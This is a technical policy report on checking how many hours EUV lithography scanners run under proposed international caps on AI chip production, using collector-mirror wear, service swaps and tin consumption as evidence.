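# Service visits, spare parts and EUV source replacements as evidence of how much a lithography machine has run

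## What would be checked, and why look at parts and repairs?

A lithography machine, or scanner, uses light to print circuit patterns onto wafers, the thin discs of silicon that chips are made from. Some proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) would cap the production of the advanced chips that AI systems run on. Under such a cap, a country might keep its scanners and declare how many hours it runs them. Other countries would then need a way to check the declaration. The parts a scanner wears out and the repairs it needs could provide evidence, since both depend on how much the machine has run.

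### How a scanner works

Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Inside a chip factory, or fab, the wafer moves between machines that add and remove material, and it returns to the scanner for each layer that needs a pattern. Before each pass, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film called resist. The scanner then shines light onto a patterned plate, the reticle, and projects a shrunken image of it onto the resist, one small rectangle, or field, at a time. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019), a presentation from the Dutch scanner maker ASML, describes a standard speed test in which each wafer carries 96 fields of 26 by 33 millimetres.

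The wavelength of the light largely determines how fine a pattern the scanner can print. The smallest feature it can print is CD = k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ depends on the process, typically lies between 0.3 and 0.4, and cannot go below 0.25.

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light from an excimer laser. The most capable are immersion scanners, which use light of 193 nanometres and hold a film of water between the last lens and the wafer to raise the numerical aperture. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light of 13.5 nanometres. Fomenkov gives a resolution of 13 nanometres for an EUV scanner with a numerical aperture of 0.33, and his comparison of machine types implies roughly 40 nanometres for immersion DUV. A fab can make finer features with DUV by splitting one layer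 across several exposures, but each extra exposure takes scanner time.

Almost every material absorbs EUV light, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), so an EUV scanner uses mirrors instead of lenses. EUV light is also much harder to make. A droplet generator melts tin and pushes it through a nozzle, producing a stream of droplets about 27 micrometres across that travel at about 80 metres a second. One laser pulse spreads each droplet into a target about 400 micrometres wide. A second pulse, from a carbon dioxide laser, heats the target into a plasma that gives off EUV light. A large collector mirror beside the plasma gathers the light and sends it towards the reticle and the wafer. The sequence repeats about 50,000 times a second.

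### Why chip output depends on scanner time

Since a wafer has to come back to a scanner for every patterned layer, a simple sum gives the most that a fab can produce:

finished wafers = scanners × hours × wafers per hour ÷ exposures per finished wafer

Other machines can keep a fab's output below this figure, and faulty chips reduce the useful output further. But a fab that is short of scanner time cannot make up for it by buying other equipment. It would need more scanners, faster scanners, or chip designs that require fewer exposures.

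Additional advanced scanners are hard to get. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and according to AEI, each one costs $150 million to $400 million and has over 100,000 parts. An internal ASML presentation listed 314 EUV systems in operation worldwide and another 26 in retirement, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* (2026). That is few enough for an outside body to list individually, which is partly why scanners are appealing as a point of control.

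Listing the machines does not show how much they run, though. Suppose an agreement lets a country or company, the host, keep its scanners for phone chips and other permitted products, but limits the hours they run. The host declares its hours of use to an inspectorate, which checks the declarations. Each machine keeps a log, but the inspectorate cannot simply trust it, because the host owns the machine, controls the building and employs the engineers. The useful measure of cheating is the overrun, which is actual use divided by declared use. A host that declares 2,000 hours and runs 4,000 has an overrun of 2.

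The calendar limits how large an overrun can get. A year has 8,760 hours. Fomenkov reports that EUV light sources at customers' sites were available for more than 85% of the time over a 13-week period, which would come to roughly 7,400 hours a year. On that figure, a host that declares 2,000 hours could reach an overrun of about 3.7, while one that declares 6,000 could barely pass 1.2. The tighter the limit, the more there is to hide, and the more the inspectorate needs evidence from outside the log. (Newer machines may be available for longer, which would raise both numbers somewhat.)

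### What existing proposals would check

Several proposals would monitor chip production, but none of their plans for fabs uses spare parts, repair visits or wear to measure how much a scanner has run.

The most detailed treaty text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft that aims to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. Under Article VI, a central technical body would coordinate monitoring of AI chip plants and key production inputs. Plants that cannot feasibly be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. Members could transfer chipmaking equipment among themselves only if the treaty's executive council agreed by consensus. Paragraph 7 would let the council cap yearly output of AI chips, with room to replace old ones, so that no member builds up the capacity for a sudden breakout. Limiting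 scanner hours would be one way to implement that cap, although the draft does not propose it.

Article VI leaves the monitoring methods to a future annex. The notes to the article suggest starting with memory production, logic chip fabrication, later assembly steps and key inputs such as EUV machines. Neither the article nor its notes mention the parts or servicing the machines need. A closely related treaty text online, If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, includes lithography in its definition of chip manufacturing equipment but also leaves out spare parts and service. An annex could add them.

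*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives chip supply chains one paragraph and refers readers elsewhere for the rest. It suggests tracking specialised equipment and materials, including EUV machines, to identify all the relevant fabs. That would help to find a secret fab but would do little to show that a declared fab is running longer than its owner admits.

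*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the question of quantity. Its ten methods include customs data on the movement of critical equipment, energy monitoring aimed at data centres, and inspections of chip plants. Inspectors could count a plant's lithography machines, or measure its floor area, to put an upper bound on the number of chips it can make.

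Such a bound can be very loose. Fomenkov's figures show that the world's EUV scanners exposed about 2.5 million wafers between January 2018 and some time in 2019. At 125 wafers an hour, the rated speed of the main model of the day, that is only 20,000 hours of work. Fabs had 38 machines of that model by mid-2019, so the average is around 530 hours each, even ignoring the older machines that did some of the work. Many of the 38 had only recently arrived, and fabs were still learning to use them, but anyone who inferred output from the number of machines would still have overestimated it many times over. A host with capped hours could likewise run its machines well past the hours it declared without exceeding the bound.

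On-site checks could narrow the gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs, partly to confirm their claimed manufacturing capacity. It lists inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits, and rates the approach as highly feasible within a year. An inventory audit could easily include stored scanner parts, but the paper's entry on this approach does not specify which inventories would be audited.

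The nearest forerunner of the parts method is Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. An appendix there sets out exactly this form of cheating, in which a state reports its chipmaking machines accurately and under-reports what they produce. Baker offers three ways to detect it:

- instruments on the production machines or their power systems;
- monitoring of the fab's purchases, to look for undeclared chipmaking materials;
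- permanent checks at the perimeter, to look for undeclared shipments of chips.

Baker also suggests monitoring the perimeter for incoming machine components, but in order to catch whole machines that the host has not declared. With a small extension, the same monitoring could count components as a sign of how heavily the declared machines are used, though Baker does not propose this. Baker presents the appendix as an illustration of what is possible, not as a policy recommendation.

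In the debate over export controls, AEI recommends restricting servicing of the DUV machines already in China. The aim is to cut the machines' output by exploiting their dependence on outside help. An inspectorate would use the same dependence to estimate output.

### Four measures of use

Before an inspectorate can compare wear with declared hours, it has to be clear about what "use" means. There are at least four candidates.

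| Measure | What it counts | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hours powered on | All time with the machine switched on, idle time included | A machine can stay on all year and print nothing |
| Exposure hours | Time during which the source makes light for exposing wafers | Wafers per hour vary with the model and the process |
| Pulses | Separate flashes of light, usually in gigapulses (Gp), or billions | Some processes need more pulses for each wafer |
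| Wafer exposures | Passes of a wafer through the scanner | A finished wafer needs many passes |

Here, "declared hours" means exposure hours. They are a sensible thing to declare, but the number of chips made per hour varies. Fomenkov gives a speed of 125 wafers an hour for ASML's NXE:3400B and 170 for its successor, the NXE:3400C. In 1,000 declared hours at rated speed, the older machine makes 125,000 wafer exposures and the newer one makes 170,000, which is 36% more. If a chip design needs 20 EUV exposures per wafer, that is enough for 6,250 and 8,500 finished wafers respectively.

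The number of wafers a scanner exposes per hour depends on the process as well as the model. Dose is the light energy the resist needs per square centimetre. ASML measured the 170 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 millijoules, but exposed resist at 35 millijoules in a separate durability test. The higher dose requires 75% more light per wafer, so at the same source power the scanner exposes fewer wafers per hour. The drop is smaller than that figure suggests because the time spent moving and aligning wafers stays the same.

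Pulses relate much more steadily to hours. A source firing continuously at 50,000 pulses a second makes 180 million pulses an hour, so one gigapulse takes about five and a half hours. In practice the source pauses while the scanner moves between fields and swaps wafers, and an agreement would have to specify whether those pauses count towards declared hours.

Damage to parts of the light source should follow the number of pulses, and an inspectorate can estimate exposure hours fairly directly from that number. To estimate chip output from those hours, it would also need to know the scanner model, the dose and the number of exposures in each design. A host could keep to its declared hours and still raise its output with a faster machine or a more sensitive resist, and evidence from the light source would not reveal the increase.

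### Why wear is evidence

The physical effects of running a machine for 2,000 hours are harder to remove than the hours in its log, which can be edited. Each droplet the laser hits uses up some tin, and the collector mirror, which sits beside the plasma, reflects less light as it ages. The host can accept a dimmer source and slower production, or it can replace the worn part. Replacements for EUV machines normally come from ASML, which will have its own records of the parts it shipped and the repairs it carried out. To support a false log, the host would have to hide the parts it used and also find a way around the supplier's records, which it does not hold.

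The inference is simple arithmetic. If a part lasts for 90 Gp, or about 500 hours of continuous firing (an invented figure), a host that declares 2,000 hours should use about four of them. If deliveries and stocks show that it used eight, the best estimate is 4,000 hours and an overrun of 2. In practice, some parts fail early and engineers replace others before they have to, so eight replacements might be consistent with anything from 3,000 to 5,000 hours. The method's usefulness would depend largely on how wide that range is and whether a host could get parts that are never counted.

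Nuclear inspectors do something broadly similar when they check a state's declared accounts of nuclear material against their own measurements, as Baker describes. Parts records would be one independent check on a scanner among others, such as electricity meters and laser pulse counters. They are particularly attractive because a working fab generates many of them anyway. No public study has tested the whole method, so any estimate of its strength has to start from published measurements of how quickly individual parts wear out.

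## How fast does use wear out an EUV collector mirror?

ASML has published wear rates for the collector mirror as the share of reflectivity lost per billion pulses. At 2019 rates, a busy scanner would have used up several mirrors a year. Mirrors now last much longer, and a fab can choose when to replace them, so the number of replacements is a weaker guide to how much a scanner has run than it once was. The condition of each used mirror may be a better guide.

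### From laser pulse to lost reflectivity

The collector is a concave mirror about 650 millimetres across, according to WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019), which reports a talk by ASML's Anthony Yen. It sits near the bottom of the source vessel, the vacuum chamber where the laser hits the tin, and faces up towards the plasma. A coating of 40 to 50 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers reflects the EUV light. Each pair reflects a little, and the layers are spaced so that the reflections add up. *Tin Mitigation in EUV Sources*, a textbook chapter by Panici and Ruzic, puts the maximum reflectivity of such a coating at 74% in theory and 68% in practice. A complete collector reflects less, and Fomenkov lists 41% among the operating figures for a 250-watt source.

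Wear begins when the main laser pulse turns the tin into plasma. Electrons are light and escape first, leaving behind positively charged tin ions that repel each other. Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues explain in *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* that some of the ions reach energies of several thousand electronvolts, compared with a few tens for the plasma as a whole. Ions that fast can knock atoms out of the mirror's coating, lodge in it or blur the boundaries between its layers.

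The plasma also releases slower tin, as vapour and tiny particles, which settles on the mirror. One nanometre of tin absorbs about 10% of EUV light, according to *EUV optics lifetime* (van Kampen, 2016). Light crosses the film twice, before and after reflection, so a nanometre of tin should reduce the mirror's reflectivity by nearly a fifth.

*Induction of tin pest for cleaning tin-drop contaminated optics* (2017) describes how some tin collects on the walls of the vessel, where laser light can melt it, and then drips onto the mirror below. Panici and Ruzic attribute most of the lost reflectivity to large tin particles, many of them from the walls, because the gas in the vessel cannot stop them. optiX fab (2013), a company that coats collectors, also identified tin deposits as the main form of damage on mirrors from an early EUV model, ahead of ion damage, oxidation and blistering.

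ASML protects the mirror with hydrogen, at a pressure of about 100 pascals, or a thousandth of an atmosphere. The gas slows the ions through collisions, and its flow carries tin vapour away from the mirror. It also cleans. The plasma and its light split some of the hydrogen molecules into single atoms, which react with tin on the mirror to form a gas called stannane:

Sn + 4H → SnH₄

Pumps then remove the stannane. More hydrogen would stop more ions, but it would also absorb more EUV light. Designers typically accept losing 20% to 30% of the light to the gas, according to Fomenkov and colleagues.

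Some of the stannane breaks up before it reaches the pumps, particularly on surfaces that already carry tin, and leaves its tin behind. Fomenkov and colleagues express the result as

net cleaning rate = rate of stannane formation × (1 − share of tin redeposited)

The tin that builds up on the mirror is the small difference between the tin that arrives and the tin that leaves. If hydrogen removed 90% of the arriving tin instead of 95% (both invented figures), twice as much tin would build up over the same number of pulses.

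In 2018, while ASML was developing its 250-watt source, the collector would start to degrade extremely fast after several hours of operation (Brunton 2022, *What have materials got to do with it?*). Engineers suspected heat, gas flow and mechanical faults before tracing the problem to chemistry. They solved it by changing the conditions inside the source. The patent *Prolonging optical element lifetime in an EUV lithography system* describes one way to change such conditions, by adding a controlled amount of another gas. An inspectorate would therefore need a wear rate for the particular source design and some assurance that the host was running it under normal conditions.

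### How the wear rate has fallen

ASML's percentages are shares of the mirror's reflectivity when new, so a 10% loss would take a collector from 41% reflectivity to about 37%. WikiChip Fuse reports that the decline is roughly linear, so it is reasonable to quote a single rate per gigapulse.

Fomenkov gives three such rates: 0.6% per gigapulse for the NXE:3300B, 0.4% for the NXE:3350B and 0.15% for the NXE:3400B. The rate fell even though the power of the source tripled across these models, from 80 to 250 watts. Panici and Ruzic note that a brighter source makes more atomic hydrogen, which cleans the mirror faster.

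The improvement continued. Chen, in *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, a forum post summarising an ASML talk, reports a 10% drop after 200 Gp, or 0.05% per gigapulse. Panici and Ruzic cite a lower ASML figure of 0.04%. The table below uses the rates from Fomenkov and Chen to calculate how many pulses it would take to reach each of three possible levels of loss.

| Machines | Loss per Gp | Gp to lose 10% | Gp to lose 20% | Gp to lose 50% |
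|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3300B | 0.6% | 17 | 33 | 83 |
| NXE:3350B | 0.4% | 25 | 50 | 125 |
| NXE:3400B, 2019 | 0.15% | 67 | 133 | 333 |
| Customers' machines, 2021 | 0.05% | 200 | 400 | 1,000 |

### Converting pulses to time

A "pulse" here means one droplet turned into plasma, even though the laser system hits each droplet more than once. At 50,000 pulses a second, 100 billion pulses (100 Gp) take two million seconds, or about 23 days of continuous light, and 200 Gp take about 46 days.

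A working scanner takes longer, because its source pauses between fields and wafers. The share of time the source spends firing is its duty cycle, and Fomenkov and colleagues treat 60% as typical for a scanner that exposes 100 wafers an hour. At that duty cycle, 100 Gp takes about 39 days of production and 200 Gp about 77. If the source is also out of service 15% of the time, the figures rise to about 45 and 91 calendar days.

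The duty cycle also varies. With a brighter source, the scanner exposes each field faster and spends a larger share of its time moving between fields. As the mirror loses reflectivity, each exposure takes longer and that share falls.

The number of pulses an agreement allows depends on how it defines an hour. If 2,000 declared hours include only the time when the source is firing, they allow 360 Gp. If they also include the short pauses between fields and wafers, they allow 216 Gp at a 60% duty cycle. A host that declared hours under the second definition but ran its machines under the first could fire almost 1.7 times as many pulses as it declared, without editing its logs.

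The inspectorate also needs to know the pulse rate, which is rising. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) reports that ASML raised the droplet frequency for the NXE:3800E. ASML plans to reach 100,000 droplets a second in a 1,000-watt source around 2030 or later, according to *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* (Tom's Hardware). At that rate, 100 Gp would take less than 12 days of continuous light. The 1,000-watt source is so far a proof of concept (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*).

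### Current machines

ASML does not seem to have published a wear rate for the NXE:3800E or for its High-NA EXE machines (numerical aperture 0.55). Hummler (2024), in *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput*, describes a source of more than 500 watts with an improved collector for the NXE:3800E, but his summary gives no rate of reflectivity loss. Panici and Ruzic assume a loss of 0.08% per gigapulse for a 500-watt source, a guess they made before these machines were in use. At that rate, a mirror kept until it has lost half its reflectivity would last 625 gigapulses.

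The two product lines share the higher-power source, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*, so their mirrors may wear at similar rates. In High-NA machines, however, the source is rotated by about 28 degrees, which might change how much tin drips onto the collector. Heijmerikx, a product manager at ASML, reports that the company has raised the power of its High-NA sources with a new kind of pre-pulse, the laser shot that spreads out the tin droplet. This could also change the wear rate, because the shape and density of the spread-out tin affect how fast the ions fly.

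The closest thing to a current figure is in *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, an undated article in the Dutch trade publication Bits&Chips, which reports that ASML's sources typically run for well over a year before the collector needs swapping.

That is hard to turn into a wear rate. A scanner that was available for 85% of the year, with a duty cycle of 60% at 50,000 pulses a second, would fire about 800 Gp. Many scanners fire fewer. Maas and colleagues count 51 machines that each exposed more than half a million wafers in 2022. At 160 wafers an hour, the rated speed of the NXE:3600D, half a million wafers would take about 3,100 hours and perhaps 340 Gp. At the 2021 wear rate, a mirror would lose 17% of its reflectivity over 340 Gp and 40% over 800 Gp. Mirrors may therefore last a year because the coating wears more slowly than in 2021, or because fabs accept dimmer mirrors.

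Either way, replacements have become rare. A mirror that lasts one year in a machine running 7,400 hours a year would last 3.7 years in a machine running 2,000. An inspectorate that counted replacements on a single capped scanner might wait years for the first one, and if the host doubled the scanner's hours, that replacement would only come sooner. ASML's long-standing lifetime target for the most critical parts of the source was 30,000 hours, according to Fomenkov and colleagues. At 2,000 hours a year, a mirror that met this target would last 15 years.

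### The source vessel and faster swaps

Tin gathers on the walls of the source vessel as well as on the mirror, and hydrogen does not fully prevent this, according to Holland High Tech's *Plasma-Assisted Removal of Tin under EUV Source Conditions*. Fomenkov and colleagues write that the built-up tin can stick out into the path of the light or the laser beam, block the exhaust and disturb the flow of hydrogen. Engineers then have to clean or replace the affected parts.

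A replacement vessel is large and would be hard to bring into a fab unnoticed. But no wear rate for the vessel or its internal parts seems to be public, so an inspectorate could not convert a replacement into a number of pulses. Upgrades would confuse the count further. For example, the NXE:3800E has a new module for managing tin, and a fab that fitted an improved module to an older machine would be replacing a part that had not worn out.

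ASML redesigned the vessel in 2019 for the NXE:3400C, mainly to make servicing faster. The new vessel has one door for swapping the collector and another for other service work. Sensors are mounted directly on the vessel, and engineers no longer have to adjust the laser beam by hand. Before the redesign, engineers had to take apart a big part of the scanner to swap the collector, according to a factory visitor's account on the website of EUV Litho, which runs workshops on the technology.

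Collector swap times fell from 120 hours on the NXE:3300B to 50 on the NXE:3350B, 28 on the NXE:3400B and under 8 on the NXE:3400C, according to Fomenkov. The last figure may be optimistic for ordinary conditions. Panici and Ruzic put the downtime at up to 24 hours in much of the installed base, and at half that or less with the modular vessel.

A five-day stop would probably show up in the machine's electricity use and in the flow of wafers through the fab. An eight-hour stop fits into one shift and looks like many others. Chen reports that availability ranged from 75% to 95% in mid-2021, so even one of the best machines would have been unavailable for around 440 hours a year. An eight-hour mirror swap would account for less than 2% of that. To detect one, an inspectorate would have to watch for the mirror arriving or leaving, or obtain the service record.

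### When to replace a mirror

A collector keeps working as it dims, so fabs have to decide when to replace it. Panici and Ruzic report that the industry defines a collector's lifetime as the time until its reflectivity falls to 50%, but that fabs typically replaced the mirror after 100 Gp or a 40% loss. A forum user replying to Chen's post says the scanner can compensate for a dim mirror by moving the wafer more slowly, until the fab finds the lower output unacceptable.

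Delaying a mirror replacement reduces output only modestly at first. If a scanner spends 60% of its time exposing wafers with a new mirror, a 10% loss of reflectivity makes each exposure take 11% longer. The movements take the same time as before, so output per hour falls by about 6%. At a 20% loss it is down by 13%, and at 50% by nearly 38%. Averaged over the mirror's whole life, the shortfall is about 3% for a fab that replaces it at a 10% loss and 6.5% for one that waits until 20%. The second fab produces around 3.5% less than the first, but its mirrors last twice as long.

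A fab that wanted to expose as many wafers as possible would weigh the dimming against the time lost to each swap. If the mirror dims steadily and new mirrors cost nothing, the best moment to swap is when the mirror has lost a share L of its reflectivity:

L = √(k² + 2k) − k

Here k is the share of reflectivity that the mirror would lose if the source fired for as long as a swap takes. On the NXE:3300B, the 120-hour swap gives a k of 13%, and the best time to swap is when the mirror has lost 40% of its reflectivity. The best time is at a 12% loss for the NXE:3400B, and at a 4% loss for a machine with the wear rate of 2021 and an eight-hour swap.

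A fab that cared only about output would swap mirrors at a similar interval on all three machines. The interval is 66 Gp for the NXE:3300B, 77 Gp for the NXE:3400B and 74 Gp for the 2021 machine, even though wear per pulse fell by a factor of 12. Mirrors that stay in place for over a year are used far beyond that interval, presumably because of their price. *In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination on mirrors* (2018) describes the collector as an expensive consumable. The decision to swap therefore depends on the price of mirrors and the value of wafers, and both would change under an agreement that limited chip production.

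This lets a dishonest host hide a lot of extra use. Suppose a host declares 2,000 hours of firing a year, its mirrors lose 0.05% per gigapulse, and it says it swaps them at a 10% loss. It should use 1.8 mirrors a year on average. If it secretly runs for 4,000 hours and swaps at a 20% loss, it also uses 1.8 mirrors a year. The number of mirrors matches the declaration even though the machine has run for twice the declared hours, an overrun of 2. Swapping later lowers its hourly output by a few per cent, but the host can easily make that up because a capped machine has plenty of idle time.

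An agreement could set the level of reflectivity loss at which the host must replace a mirror. The inspectorate would have to measure reflectivity to enforce this rule, and it could then add up the losses instead of counting mirrors. In this example, the honest host's mirrors would lose a total of 18% in a year, and the dishonest host's 36%.

### What a returned mirror could show

The basic estimate is a division:

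pulses received = share of reflectivity lost ÷ loss per gigapulse

If a mirror comes back with 80% of its original reflectivity, it has received 500 gigapulses at a wear rate of 0.04% per gigapulse, or 250 at the 0.08% that Panici and Ruzic assume for a 500-watt source. At 50,000 pulses a second, that is about 2,800 or 1,400 hours of firing. Uncertainty about the wear rate alone could therefore hide the fact that a machine ran twice as long as declared.

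Accidents and cleaning would widen the range. A large drip of tin could make a lightly used mirror look heavily used. Cleaning, which engineers can sometimes do without removing the mirror, would make a heavily used mirror look less used. Drips leave spots, while a film from tin vapour should be more even, so an inspector with a map of reflectivity across the whole surface might be able to exclude the spots and estimate use from the rest.

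Tin thickness is a poor record of total use, since hydrogen keeps removing tin from the surface. Damage from ions could be more durable, because hydrogen cannot rebuild layers that ions have worn away or mixed together, and it may not reach tin buried in the coating. An inspector could look for buried tin and blurred layers in a small sample of the coating, even on a cleaned mirror. optiX fab found damage only in the top section of the coating on the mirrors it studied, so the sample could be shallow.

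It is unclear whether this would work. Newer sources are designed to stop most fast ions before they reach the mirror, so there may be too little damage to measure. The inspectorate would also need reference mirrors of the same design with trustworthy pulse counts, and ASML is probably the only organisation that could supply enough of them.

Some practical problems are easier to solve. The inspectorate needs to know each mirror's reflectivity when new and to identify the mirror reliably, or the host could hand over a less worn one. It also has to account for the mirror still in the machine at the end of the year, which may hold all of the evidence when mirrors last for several years.

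A patent application by Bakshi and Wurm (2009), *Systems and Methods for In-Situ Reflectivity Degradation Monitoring of Optical Collectors*, describes a way to track a collector's loss of reflectivity inside the machine. With readings at the start and end of each year, an inspectorate could estimate use whether or not the host had replaced the mirror, provided it could trust instruments installed in the host's own scanner.

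The same readings could reduce the uncertainty about the wear rate. Inspectors could watch a scanner for several weeks, count the pulses themselves and measure the mirror's reflectivity before and after. At 0.05% per gigapulse, 100 Gp would remove 5%, so inspectors who could measure that change to within half a percentage point would know the machine's wear rate to within 10%. The host could still change the gas mixture or laser settings after the inspectors left, so they would have to repeat the test occasionally, preferably with little notice.

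## Does tin consumption show how long the light source ran?

A collector mirror can stay in a machine for over a year, but the source needs fresh tin the whole time it runs. The weight of tin a source uses is a good measure of how long its droplets flowed. It is a poorer measure of how long the source made light, because droplets can keep flowing when the laser is not hitting them. Tin is also cheap and easy to buy, so it may be better to track the droplet generator than the tin.

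### How the droplet generator works

The generator holds tin in a steel reservoir and heats it above its melting point of 232°C. Pressurised inert gas forces the liquid through a filter, which removes particles that could block the nozzle, and then out of the nozzle in a thin jet. Fomenkov gives the droplet speed as 80 metres a second. Reaching that speed requires a gas pressure of at least half the density of tin times the speed squared, which is about 22 megapascals, or more than 200 times atmospheric pressure.

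Left alone, a jet of tin breaks up into uneven drops. *Refill and replacement method for droplet generator* (Tu, Chang and colleagues, 2021), a patent from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, describes an actuator that surrounds the narrow tube leading to the nozzle and controls how the droplets leave it. Its vibrations make the jet break up regularly. In an example from Fomenkov and colleagues, the jet first forms about five million small droplets a second, which then merge in groups of about 100 to make 50,000 larger droplets a second, spaced 1.5 millimetres apart. The spacing matters because the plasma from one droplet can deform the next.

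Any tin droplet that the laser misses flies across the vessel into a catcher. *EUV Light Source and Apparatus for EUV Lithography* (Cheng, Chang and colleagues, 2020), a TSMC patent application, describes a catcher heated to between 250°C and 300°C, which keeps the tin liquid.

### How much tin a source uses

The weight of a droplet follows from its size:

mass = density × π × diameter³ ÷ 6

Liquid tin weighs about 7 grams per cubic centimetre, so a droplet 27 micrometres across weighs 72 billionths of a gram. At 50,000 droplets a second, the source uses 3.6 milligrams of tin a second, or 13 grams an hour. A year of unbroken running would take about 114 kilograms, or 16 litres. If the laser hits every droplet, one gigapulse uses 72 grams, and 2,000 hours of firing use 26 kilograms.

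These figures depend heavily on droplet size. With 30-micrometre droplets, tin use rises from 13 grams an hour to about 18. Fomenkov and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 30 micrometres, and at 20 micrometres the source would use only 5.3 grams an hour. An inspectorate that relied on published sizes could be wrong by a factor of three.

Weighing the tin that a particular machine uses over a known period would work better. A machine that runs droplets continuously at 13 grams an hour uses about 2.2 kilograms in a week, which is easy to weigh accurately.

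The flow of tin depends mainly on the nozzle and the gas pressure, and very little on the number of droplets per second. Fomenkov shows images of droplets from a single nozzle at almost constant pressure. They are 37 micrometres across at 30,000 droplets a second and 14 micrometres across at 500,000. The total flow differs by only about 10% between the two rates, and rounding in the diameters could account for that.

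Tin consumption therefore tracks running time more closely than pulse count. If a host raised the droplet rate without changing the pressure or the nozzle, it would get more pulses from the same weight of tin. It could also fit a smaller nozzle after the inspectors had measured the flow. Droplets of 24 micrometres contain 30% less tin than droplets of 27 micrometres, although each would probably give less light.

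### Do droplets flow when no wafer is being exposed?

Tin droplets probably keep flowing while the light is off, at least during short pauses. Fomenkov and colleagues describe the droplet generator as providing a constant stream. ASML's patent *Method of and apparatus for supply and recovery of target material* mentions systems in which the generator runs continuously and the laser alone starts and stops the light.

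*Method for LPP Drive Laser Output During EUV Non-Output Periods* (Partlo, Sandstrom and colleagues, 2019), another ASML patent, explains why it is convenient to keep the droplet generator running between bursts of light. A scanner uses light in bursts, typically of about half a second, and stopping and restarting the droplets each time would be complicated. In this design the laser keeps firing too, which holds its optics at a steady temperature. Between bursts, a control circuit delays each pulse by about half the interval between droplets so that it misses them.

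A patent does not prove that machines in fabs work this way. If they do, neither tin flow nor the laser's electricity use would show whether the source is exposing wafers or waiting to do so.

What an inspectorate can get from tin is an upper limit:

hours of firing ≤ tin used ÷ tin flow per hour

The limit that tin use sets on firing time would be fairly close for a machine that was always busy. At a 60% duty cycle, 2,000 hours of firing would take about 3,300 hours of production and 43 kilograms of tin, of which the laser would hit 26. If an agreement included the short pauses in declared hours, tin use would match the declaration more closely.

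A capped machine has much longer idle periods, which could make the limit useless. Suppose a host declares 2,000 hours of firing a year but leaves the droplets on for 7,000 hours. The machine uses 91 kilograms of tin, and it would use the same amount if the host secretly fired the source for 4,000 hours.

An agreement could require the host to stop the droplets whenever the machine is idle for more than, say, an hour. But stopping them can damage the generator. ASML warns that if the nozzle cools below tin's melting point, particles can form in the tin or come loose from the walls and clog the nozzle when it heats up again. The host could keep the nozzle hot while the stream is off, which should reduce the risk. Otherwise, the rule would make tin consumption better evidence of how long the source ran but generator replacements worse evidence, because some generators would fail from restarts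 instead of long use.

### Where the tin goes

An inspectorate could learn more by weighing the tin that comes out as well as the tin that goes in. In 2007, before EUV machines were in production, Richardson, Takenoshita and Schmid, in *Tin inventory for HVM EUVL sources*, set out a simple balance for each droplet:

tin supplied = tin used to make light + tin retrieved + tin wasted

One paper estimated that a source using pure tin droplets would need a supply of 4 kilograms of tin a week, with 3 kilograms retrieved and 1 kilogram wasted. Only 9 grams would produce EUV light. The estimate assumed droplets of 52 micrometres, much larger than today's, that flowed only during exposure, for 9 seconds out of every 36. With a continuous stream and the other assumptions unchanged, the supply would be about 16 kilograms a week. The equations include a term for tin that passes through while the scanner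 changes wafers, and according to the paper, every source with a continuous supply needs this term.

For an inspectorate, the useful division is by where the tin ends up.

| Where the tin ends up | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir and refill tank | Level sensors | The host controls the sensors |
| Droplet catcher | Drain and weigh | The host could add or remove tin |
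| Bucket below the vessel walls | Drain and weigh | Some tin stays on the walls |
| Vessel walls and collector mirror | Inspect the vessel when it is open | Hard to weigh in place |
| Exhaust, as stannane gas | Measure tin in the exhaust or its filters | Needs separate instruments |

The catcher collects the droplets that the laser missed, so subtracting its contents from the tin supplied gives the tin that the laser hit. Dividing that by 72 grams per gigapulse gives the number of gigapulses. In the example above, both hosts used 91 kilograms of tin. At the end of the year, the honest host would have 65 kilograms in the catcher, while the one that fired for 4,000 hours would have 39.

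This assumes that the catcher contains only whole droplets. It may also collect some tin from droplets that the laser hit. Richardson and colleagues assumed that a source could retrieve half the tin in each of those droplets. If all of that half reached the catcher, the two hosts would have 78 and 65 kilograms, a much smaller difference. Inspectors could measure how much of this tin reaches the catcher in a given design by running a machine at a known duty cycle and weighing the tin collected.

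Cheating would also be easy if the host handled the tin. The host could buy 26 kilograms of ordinary tin, melt it and add it to the container from the catcher. The inspectorate would need to seal the container or watch engineers drain it. ASML's patent describes a drain that might help. Tin solidifies in a cavity and plugs the drain until a heater melts it. Removing tin is then a separate event that inspectors could attend, and it does not require opening the vessel.

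### Recycling

Richardson and colleagues thought most of the designs they studied would need to recycle tin because of the amount they would use. Cheng and colleagues propose a system that would filter tin from the catcher, and from a heated bucket that collects tin running down the vessel walls, and return it to the generator. The filter removes particles larger than one or two micrometres. The system is meant to reduce downtime, because engineers would refill the generator and empty the bucket less often. The application describes possible designs and does not show that TSMC's fabs recycle tin.

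Recycling tin would let a host run longer on the same purchases. At a 60% duty cycle, 40% of the droplets reach the catcher unused. If the host returned them all to the generator, it would need 7.8 grams of fresh tin an hour instead of 13, and it could run 1.7 times as long as one would estimate from its purchases. If it also recovered half the tin from the droplets that the laser hit, it could run 3.3 times as long.

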